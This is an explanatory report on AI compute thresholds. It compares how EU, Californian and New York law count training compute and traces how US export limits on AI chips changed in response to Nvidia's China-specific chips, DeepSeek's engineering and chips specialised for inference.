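| Pistillo and Villalobos | Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions | 14 times as many tokens | 10 times |

Inference compute can replace the most training compute in mathematics and coding, because a program can often check whether an answer is right. The system can then make thousands of attempts and keep one that works. On one coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute replaced more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

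The last row of the table shows how a model below the European threshold can catch up with a larger one by using more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla grouped published benchmark results by training compute and number of tokens, and averaged the ten best in each group. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the increase at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but these token counts give an increase of about 14 times.

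The gap is smaller in FLOP, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If both models are compute-optimal, the smaller one, trained with 10^24 FLOP, uses about 10^11 operations per token, and the larger one uses about 3.2 times as many. The test then takes 1.6 × 10^17 operations on the smaller model and 3.5 × 10^16 on the larger one, a ratio of 4.5. The smaller model's developer saved 9 × 10^24 operations in training, and could run the test about 70 million times before the extra inference used up that saving. With about 200 questions per test, that is about 14 billion answers. A service with hundreds of millions of users might give that many within a few months, but someone with a few thousand hard questions would keep almost all of the saving.

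This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference, though. Newer models perform better for each FLOP of training, and the two groups may differ in age as well as in size. Most of the training figures are third-party estimates.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison, because the company released them on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Extra reasoning seems to make up for less training compute better on easier tasks than on harder ones. Even the larger model, trained with about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the European threshold.

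Ruiloba Portilla also found diminishing returns to inference among models from every half-year studied, which suggests that training compute still limits what a model can do. However, the number of tokens a model can use before its score levels off has generally grown. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a system makes many separate attempts and picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos use this method to illustrate large trades between training and inference compute in mathematics and coding.

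Heavy inference is also getting cheaper. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. At the estimated yearly rate, a developer who needs ten times more inference to make up for a smaller training run pays about what a competitor with a larger model paid a year or so earlier.

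DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, is the best-known model to reach the frontier from below the European threshold. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, and notes that it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. Long reasoning helps explain how R1 could compete with larger models that answer directly, but not why it matched o1, which also reasons at length. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the match came from DeepSeek's training efficiency.

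### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute crosses the threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. According to the Act's preamble, the total includes compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

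Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data that the developer keeps private. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Much of what Ord calls inference-during-training is therefore included in the European total.

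The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers loosens a TPP limit but not the European threshold, because under the European rule twice as many operations add twice as much to the total.

But the guidelines leave out several things that improve models. A developer need not count evaluations, failed experiments or publicly available synthetic data. The guidelines also exclude the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors consider the exclusion of reward models a serious omission, because the quality of the scoring largely determines what the model learns. They point out that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

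The largest gap in training-compute thresholds comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger model, Behemoth. Under the guidelines, the computation used to generate the teacher's private output counts towards the student's total if the student trains on that output, but the computation used to train the teacher does not.

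Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never releases it. It then uses 4 × 10^24 to pre-train a student, 2 × 10^24 to have the teacher write private training data, and 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning with a reward model that took another 10^24 to train. The student's European total excludes training the teacher and the reward model, so it is 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, although the whole project took 6 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos described this manoeuvre before the guidelines came out. They estimated that reusing a model can cut the compute needed for a new one by up to a factor of ten, and suggested lowering the threshold tenfold for models made this way.

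A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose this fraction because it expected a modification of that size to change the model significantly. The training that gave R1-Zero its large gain in mathematics used only a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute. Another company could train a downloaded model the same way and stay below the one-third threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

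California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a state department must review the definitions every year.

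| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, even if discarded | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Inference after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

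New York passed a law that would have closed the distillation gap, but has since removed the relevant clause. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, regardless of the distilled model's own training compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment in March 2026 removed both the cost condition and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definition now follows California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

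### Do the thresholds still select the right models?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024, shortly before o1 was released, that compute thresholds are short-sighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her view that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. She also objects that thresholds ignore improvements made after training, and reasoning models have since borne out this objection.

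Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors add that a model's abilities depend on the tools around it. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes Claude models much better at programming by giving them access to other software, with no further training. They also doubt that adjusting the threshold would be enough. Regulators could lower it periodically if pre-training had merely become more efficient, but several stages now contribute to capability and affect one another, so nobody knows how much capability a given total of compute represents.

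Defenders reply that a threshold doesn't have to measure capability precisely. Ord cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler for the view that it lets regulators single out a few potentially dangerous systems and leave the great majority of models alone. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities in every model above the threshold, and restrict a model only if the results justify it. Testing every new model would be a heavy burden on start-ups, and other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release. This defence assumes that the most capable models are the ones that took the most compute. Despite their criticism, Epoch AI and its co-authors also expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the biggest spenders.

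MIRI's technical governance team wants to use thresholds as prohibitions, so it needs a stronger defence of them. Its proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which partly addresses the complaint that reinforcement learning achieves more per FLOP. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP and would have exceeded that limit. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful, because models with more training compute did better at any inference budget, but that whoever sets them should account for the gains from inference.

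The models of 2025 only partly support the defenders of training-compute thresholds. The largest training run no longer reliably produces the best model. OpenAI increased pre-training about tenfold for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. According to an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, used less training compute, but GPT-6 was expected to use more. This matters little if the threshold is used as a filter, because it only needs to catch both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and both were probably well above 10^25 FLOP.

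DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case for thresholds because it reached o1's level but fell below the European threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed it too, by a factor of almost 30. Transformer's defence still holds, because it covers only the first appearance of a dangerous capability, and o1 came out several months before R1. That may be enough for a safety regulator who wants early warning. But a government that uses export controls to keep a rival behind cares just as much about who catches up, so a threshold that catches only the leader is of little use to it. It's hard to tell how common cases like R1 have become, because developers of most closed models don't disclose their training compute.

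The European threshold has begun to cover too many models. Around 20 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) does list a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Raising the threshold would make it selective again, but more models like R1 would fall below it.

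Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute is below the threshold. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that in February 2026 the Commission gave lower priority to the detailed criteria for such designations.

Even for the models it catches, a filter's value depends on the tests that follow. Caparelli Piochi warns that tests with a fixed amount of inference can miss what a model can do with more, and cites evidence that small models with extended reasoning can beat models 14 times their size at standard settings. The gap between tested and actual ability widens when a model works as an agent, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with its own long reasoning. Testers therefore need to give a model as much inference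 as its future users could afford, and retest it as prices fall.

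## How have US export thresholds changed with chips and workloads?

The United States has changed its chip thresholds repeatedly, with new rules or requirements in October 2022, October 2023, April 2025 and January 2026. The European Union, by contrast, has kept its training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP since legislators settled on it in 2023. Nvidia twice designed chips for China that stayed within the latest US limits, and each time the US government later restricted those chips.

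### October 2022: fast arithmetic and fast links

The first rule applied only to chips that had a processing score (the forerunner of TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. In the legal text, BIS required a chip to meet the interconnect condition and one of four versions of the processing limit. Kendler (2022) confirmed that both were required in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the text of a briefing by the BIS official in charge of export administration. Some summaries wrongly put "or" between the conditions. The mistake may have come from a lower tier of the same rule, which did use "or" but required licences only for countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea.

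Requiring both conditions kept the rule narrow. Kendler explained that officials wanted to cover only the most advanced chips and supercomputers of the day, with as little effect on trade as possible. A limit on interconnect alone would have covered chips for network switches, which move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. BIS later confirmed that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment.

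The rule put no limit on memory bandwidth. When exporters added up a chip's data traffic, they left out traffic to and from "volatile memories", which include DRAM and HBM. A chip could also have any arithmetic speed as long as its links stayed below 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia used the second gap. Its A100 chip had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and for China it produced the A800, with links of 400, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The H800 was a similar variant of the H100, with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. It kept the H100's 16-bit speed, so its score was about 15,830, more than three times the limit, but its slower links kept it outside the chip rule. The reduction had to be permanent, because the rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach the higher rate.

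Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit speed, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. It may have done this because a separate part of the 2022 rule restricted supercomputers by their 64-bit speed.

### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's engineers adapted the training method and part of the model to the chip's slower links.

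DeepSeek's servers each held eight H800s. Inside a server, a chip could send data to the others at 200 gigabytes per second in one direction, or about 160 in practice. Each chip also had a network card that connected it to other servers at 50 gigabytes per second, or about 40 in practice. An H100 has the same kind of network card but can send 450 gigabytes per second inside the server.

DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training. In this common method, several chips share each large matrix multiplication, so slow links delay the whole calculation. The engineers instead gave different layers to different groups of chips, and spread the experts in each layer over many chips. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips process some tokens while others were in transit. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that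 traffic.

DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Like R1, V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer. If the experts were spread over eight servers, 32 to a server, a token's eight experts could all be on different servers, and its chip would have to send it over the slow network eight times. The restriction halves this worst-case traffic, because the chip sends only one copy to each server, where faster internal links pass it on to the right chips.

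The workaround used some of the H800's arithmetic capacity. During training, up to 20 of the chip's 132 processing blocks handled communication instead of the model's calculations. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips have separate hardware for communication.

V3's unusual design was only partly a response to American rules. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's internal links are slower than the H100's. But limiting each token to four servers would also save traffic on H100s, where the network between servers is nine times slower than the internal links, compared with four times on the H800. The earlier DeepSeek-V2 already used a mixture of experts and compressed attention, mainly to save arithmetic and memory.

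Those savings were large. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Zhao and colleagues consider mixtures of experts at least comparable in performance to such dense models. A tenfold saving in arithmetic probably far outweighs the effect of the slower links, but confirming that would require the same training run on H100s. The supply of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the slower links did. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over 2,000 because of what its engineers call policy and regulatory constraints.

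### October 2023: density replaces interconnect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the H800 more than a year before DeepSeek released V3. In October 2023, BIS wrote that it had learned that chips outside its first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the press release for the new rule, announced that interconnect bandwidth would no longer be a condition. It cited public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. A high processing score was now enough on its own to trigger the restrictions, so the A800 and H800 needed licences.

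BIS also added a test of performance density (TPP divided by die area), which it described in the press release as a way to pre-empt future workarounds. The limits for data-centre chips were as follows.

| Requirement for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
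| Advance notice | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Advance notice gave officials 25 days to decide whether the exporter needed a licence after all.

Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, the month the rule took effect. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the lowest limit in the third row of the table. The chip also had to stay below a density of 3.2, which at that TPP requires a die larger than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimetre die and disabled many of its cores. The disabled cores take up space but do no arithmetic, so they lowered the density to about 2.9. A new 400-square-millimetre die with the same TPP would have had a density of 5.92 and needed a full licence.

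The density test therefore covered small, efficient chips, as BIS intended. It also gave Nvidia a reason to sell a large chip with part of it switched off.

The 2023 limits did not restrict memory bandwidth, memory capacity or interconnect bandwidth. The H20 had more and faster memory than the H100, and its links were restored to 900 gigabytes per second. It was much slower than the H100 at training but could generate text for a single user faster. This result was broadly in line with BIS's stated aim, which was to ensure that the revised limits covered chips for AI training.

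Dropping the interconnect condition became a bigger drawback as mixtures of experts spread. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if communication were the only limit. With network cards of 50 gigabytes per second, sending a batch of tokens to their experts and back takes about 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two batches, so each layer takes twice as long, about 242 microseconds. Over the model's 61 layers, that is 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second for each user. With links of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, as in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Real systems are slower than either figure, but the calculation shows how much fast links can help with inference as well as training.

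BIS still had some interest in interconnect. In the same document, it asked for ideas on exempting chips that could not take part in very large training runs. One example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside the group. The chips would communicate quickly with each other, but connecting many such groups would be of little use. The H800's links were much faster, at 400 gigabytes per second.

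### April 2025: a requirement for the H20

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own in December 2024, but Nvidia could still sell the H20, which contains HBM, to China until April 2025.

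The government imposed the requirement by notifying the company, without publishing a new numerical limit. It seems to have done the same in 2022. A questioner at Kendler's briefing mentioned letters that Nvidia and its main American competitor, AMD, had received about the A100, the H100 and two AMD chips several weeks before the first rule, though Kendler would not discuss them. A letter can take effect quickly, and a phrase like "matching the H20" is harder to design around than a published number. But other exporters can't check their products against a letter they haven't seen.

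| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s, both directions) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Licence for China: Oct 2022 | Oct 2023 | Apr 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,830 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,830 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No | Yes |

Nvidia started work again on chips for China. According to the Congressional Research Service, the planned B30 would use GDDR7, a type of memory made for graphics cards, instead of HBM.

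The government then partly reversed itself. By August 2025, BIS had approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Exporters still needed a licence. The H20 had not changed since April, and AI models had not become less dependent on memory bandwidth. The Congressional Research Service describes a debate about whether sales would keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology or help them catch up. It also cites reports that BIS held back new controls during tariff talks with China.

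### January 2026: a limit for lenient review

Unlike earlier thresholds, the two introduced by the January 2026 rule determine only how BIS reviews an application to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau. They are a TPP of 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. If the chip is below both, BIS considers the application case by case instead of presuming refusal, but can still turn it down.

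A chip below these two figures can still need a licence, because the October 2023 limits remain in force. The H200, for example, has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the main limit.

BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and probably chose the limits to fit them. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, just below both limits. The official reason for the change was to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. BIS did not cite any change in what the chips could do.

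The rule's definition of DRAM bandwidth includes both HBM in the same package as the processor and graphics memory outside that package, so a chip's memory would still count if GDDR7 replaced HBM. If a chip reaches some of its DRAM over a link, the exporter must count that traffic as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. SRAM, the small, fast memory on the processor itself, does not count.

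Applicants must also report three features that the rule does not limit: interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the DRAM packaged with the chip, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. Applicants must explain any changes to the specifications since the chip model's launch. When deciding on an application, officials can therefore consider much more of the chip's computational profile than the two limits cover.

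The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them. It must list any customers in China and seven other countries who will use the chips remotely, and confirm that none of the chips are for military use.

A company's exports of a chip model to China may not exceed, in total TPP, half of its shipments of that model to customers in the United States. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its limit is zero. On a plain reading, chips like the A800, H800 and H20 therefore can't qualify for case-by-case review under this rule. To use the rule, a company has to offer China a chip that Americans also buy, which removes much of the incentive to design a special version just below the new limits. Companies still have an incentive to design chips weak enough to need no licence.

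*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is mainly about data centres that serve Chinese companies from abroad. BIS's summary of the main changes lists no new limit on chip specifications, but the rule does affect how foundries apply the existing limits. According to Morrison Foerster, when a foundry makes an advanced chip for a designer without official approval, BIS presumes that the chip is above the main licence limits. The new rule leaves foundries and packaging companies with fewer ways to show that it isn't.

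### Redesigned chips and new workloads

BIS revised the rule in October 2023 in response to how Nvidia had used the original wording. Nvidia had lowered one specification, the speed of the links between chips, and the resulting H800 was still very good at training without any new AI method. DeepSeek's later work supports BIS's judgement, since it showed that skilled engineers could train a leading model over the slower links.

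Nvidia chose the H20's TPP and die to fit the limits in the 2023 rule. Changes in AI help explain why the US later restricted the chip. When Nvidia announced it, developers were putting most of their training computation into pre-training, for which the H20 was badly suited. By April 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had shown how much a model could gain from writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. However, the reason Nvidia reported for the restriction was about supercomputers, so it is uncertain how much reasoning models influenced the decision.

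The gap existed before reasoning models, though the new workloads made it more serious. In 2022, language models were already memory-bound when generating text for a few users, and BIS explicitly left memory traffic out of its first rule.

The August 2025 approvals and most of the January 2026 rule were changes of policy. The rule's limit on DRAM bandwidth is an exception, because a chip with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory would pass a test based on TPP alone, and the H20 had shown how useful such a chip could be.

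### Normal maintenance or a flawed approach?

BIS has presented its revisions as routine. In 2023, it told exporters that it would keep reviewing the controls, including numerical parameters that might need re-evaluation. CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year because AI was changing fast. Older technology controls have also needed revision. One exporter pointed out to BIS that when the chip rule appeared in 2022, a limit on the speed of whole computers was about to rise from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops".

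There is also a good argument for starting with a narrow rule, since a broad one would have stopped many harmless sales. Officials can see how companies respond to a narrow rule and then adjust it. BIS put the first rule into effect before hearing from the public, and the comments that followed helped it replace an ambiguous score with TPP. The advance-notice tier of 2023 continued this approach by giving officials information about chips just below the main limits.

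The second rule also served BIS's stated purpose clearly better than the first, because it made Nvidia's permitted chips worse at pre-training. The H800, permitted under the first rule, had less than half the H100's link speed but kept all of its 16-bit arithmetic speed. The H20, permitted under the second, had 85 per cent less arithmetic speed than the H100, which makes it very slow for pre-training.

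Critics can reply that each correction came too late. About a year passed between the first rule and the restrictions on the A800 and H800, and 17 months between the H20's announcement and its licence requirement. Chips sold in the meantime keep working. The Congressional Research Service adds that buyers may stockpile if slow rule-making gives them advance notice. Terms set by China's competition regulator in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. BIS defended the short notice it gave in 2022 partly by arguing that a longer delay would have let Chinese buyers build up stocks.

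Routine adjustment of limits as chips improve also can't fully explain why the rules changed which features they measured. BIS included interconnect bandwidth in 2022 and dropped it in 2023, and the government brought it back for chips like the H20 in 2025. Memory bandwidth went from being explicitly excluded to being one of the two main limits. A slightly outdated limit misses only chips that are slightly too powerful, but when a rule omits a feature, companies can improve that feature as much as they like.

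BIS could have avoided some of these gaps by joining the two conditions of 2022 with "or". The rule would then have covered the A800 and H800 because of their arithmetic speed and the H20 because of its link speed. It would also have covered powerful gaming cards and some networking chips, which BIS would have had to exempt, as it later did for many consumer chips. BIS would still have had to update this wider rule, but it would have spent more of that effort exempting harmless products and less of it restricting chips that had already reached China.

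The purpose of the controls has changed along with the thresholds. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its limits by citing the danger of chips that could train frontier models. In November 2026, it wrote of computing power for "training or running" advanced models. A rule meant to restrict both training and running has to account for chips that are good at only one.

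## How do thresholds treat chips specialised for one stage of inference?

A general-purpose AI chip leaves expensive parts underused in both stages of inference. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) measured four H100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for 32 users. The chips drew 90 per cent of their rated power during prefill but only 34 per cent during decode, when much of the arithmetic hardware was idle. Prefill needs little of the speed of the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

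Some chipmakers now avoid this waste by designing separate chips for prefill and decode. A rule that scores arithmetic speed works reasonably well for prefill chips but badly for decode chips.

### How separate chips share the work

The prefill chip reads the whole prompt, builds the KV cache and sends it to a decode chip, which generates the answer. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cache of a 4,000-token prompt is 1.3 gigabytes. A network card that carries 50 gigabytes per second delivers it in 26 milliseconds, while an H100 takes more than half a second to do the prefill. An ordinary data-centre link is therefore fast enough, and the two chips can come from different makers if the software supports both.

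Nvidia divides the work further by splitting decode between GPUs and its Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), a decode accelerator based on technology licensed from the start-up Groq. Nvidia describes a data centre in which GPUs handle prefill and store the KV caches. For each new token, the GPUs compute attention and pass the results to the LPUs, which run the model's experts and pass their own results back. Repeating this exchange for every token requires a much faster connection than transferring the cache once. In another arrangement, the two kinds of chip share speculative decoding, with the LPUs running a small model to guess tokens and the GPUs checking the guesses.

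Nvidia expects decode to take up a growing share of the work. Reasoning models generate longer answers, and a system can skip part of the prefill by reusing stored results for a repeated prompt, but it still has to generate every token of the answer.

American rules score each chip separately, but a chip's value in a combined system depends on what the buyer already has. A developer with plenty of arithmetic capacity but little memory bandwidth gains much more from a decode chip than from another prefill chip with the same score.

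### Two Huawei chips with the same score

Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT are the clearest example, because they have the same compute die but different memory. Huawei built the PR for prefill and the DT for work that needs more bandwidth, such as decode. The two chips can be used to test the metric, but they are Chinese products, so they aren't examples of goods that a US export rule has stopped.

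Epoch AI gives the die's speed as 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits. Multiplying either figure by its bit length gives both chips a TPP of 8,000. The table compares them with Nvidia's H20 on a 70-billion-parameter model, using 8-bit numbers and assuming peak speeds.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,368 |
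| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Time to read a 4,000-token prompt | 0.56 s | 0.56 s | 1.9 s |
| Tokens per second for one user | 23 | 57 | 57 |

The DT writes 2.5 times as fast as the PR, but neither TPP nor performance density reflects the difference. Each chip has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which gives both a density of about 10.

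If an American company made these chips, both would need a full licence for China, since they exceed the 4,800 TPP limit. Both would also qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy, because both fall below its bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

TPP is a worse guide when the 950PR is compared with the H20. The 950PR's TPP is more than three times as high, yet the H20 generates text 2.5 times as fast for a single user. Under the October 2023 limits, the 950PR would have needed a full licence, while the H20 needed none. Stricter treatment of the 950PR makes sense if the purpose is to restrict pre-training, but a government that wants to limit how much reasoning a rival can run would need stricter limits on the H20.

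Huawei probably chose this split because of limited memory supply as well as efficiency. Epoch AI thinks the company had too little HBM for all its chips, so it gave the PR a slower memory similar to LPDDR, the type used in phones, and saved the HBM for the DT. Epoch AI infers this from the production schedule and from a purported photograph in which the PR's memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM.

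### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

The Groq 3 LPU takes specialisation further by storing parameters in the processor's own SRAM and using no HBM. Each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, 31 times the memory bandwidth of the H200.

An LPU still needs a licence for China because it also does a lot of arithmetic. Nvidia lists 9,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a tray of eight, or 1,200 trillion per chip. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Everything We Know* gives the same per-chip figure. Multiplying 1,200 by 8 bits gives each chip a TPP of 9,600, twice the main limit. Even if Nvidia's figure counts skipped multiplications, as its advertised figure for the H200 does, the TPP would be 4,800, which still requires a licence.

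The LPU appears to qualify for case-by-case review. Its TPP is less than half the limit of 21,000. A tray can hold up to 256 gigabytes of DRAM behind a separate connecting chip and another 128 gigabytes attached to the host processor. Nvidia doesn't publish the bandwidth of either, but each LPU's links to other chips carry only 2.5 terabytes per second in total, counting both directions, so DRAM traffic over those links can't reach the limit of 6.5 terabytes per second.

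The form in which Nvidia sold the LPU could change this result. Exporters must score the most integrated product, so if BIS treated a tray of eight as one product, its TPP would be 76,800 and officials would presume that a licence should be refused. The same reading would rule out a board with two H200s.

The January rule counts only DRAM, so it excludes the 150 terabytes per second of SRAM bandwidth. SRAM uses a different circuit and sits on the processor die, so its data does not cross from a separate memory chip. Excluding SRAM is also practical, because nearly every modern processor has some and can read it much faster than its main memory. A limit that counted SRAM would have to be far higher to avoid covering many ordinary chips.

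### What SRAM costs

SRAM takes up so much space on a die that each chip can hold very little of a model. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs 140 LPUs, though it fits on one H20. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs 1,342. Nvidia sells LPUs in racks of 256. A full rack holds 128 gigabytes, less than a single mainstream AI GPU, as More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* points out. The KV cache is a bigger problem. At 128,000 tokens, one user's cache for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 42.9 gigabytes, which would fill 86 LPUs. This helps explain why Nvidia leaves attention to the GPUs.

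In return, the buyer gets very fast answers. If 140 LPUs each hold part of the 70-billion-parameter model and work in turn, reading all the parameters takes about 0.47 milliseconds. Leaving out attention and the time data spends travelling between chips, one user could get about 2,100 tokens per second, compared with 57 on an H20. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report from a chip conference, says that one rack can produce 11,000 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. It adds that total output per watt falls as operators move more work to LPUs, so GPUs remain the better choice when users can wait.

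Export controls set no limit on SRAM, but the need for so many chips partly makes up for this. The 140 LPUs have a combined TPP of 1.34 million, more than 560 times that of the single H20 that could hold the same model. A Chinese company couldn't order enough LPUs to be useful without the total standing out in its supplier's licence application.

But the LPU needs a licence only because of its arithmetic speed, which a designer could reduce. Decoding for one user takes about two operations per byte at 8 bits, so 300 trillion operations per second would be enough to use the full SRAM bandwidth. A chip with that speed would have a TPP of 2,400. If its die were larger than about 405 square millimetres, its performance density would be below 5.92 and it would not need a full licence, though the exporter might have to give BIS advance notice. SRAM makes it easier to stay below that density because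 it adds die area without adding arithmetic. The chip would be about as fast as the LPU when serving one user, but slower when serving several at once.

### The dispute over sales to China

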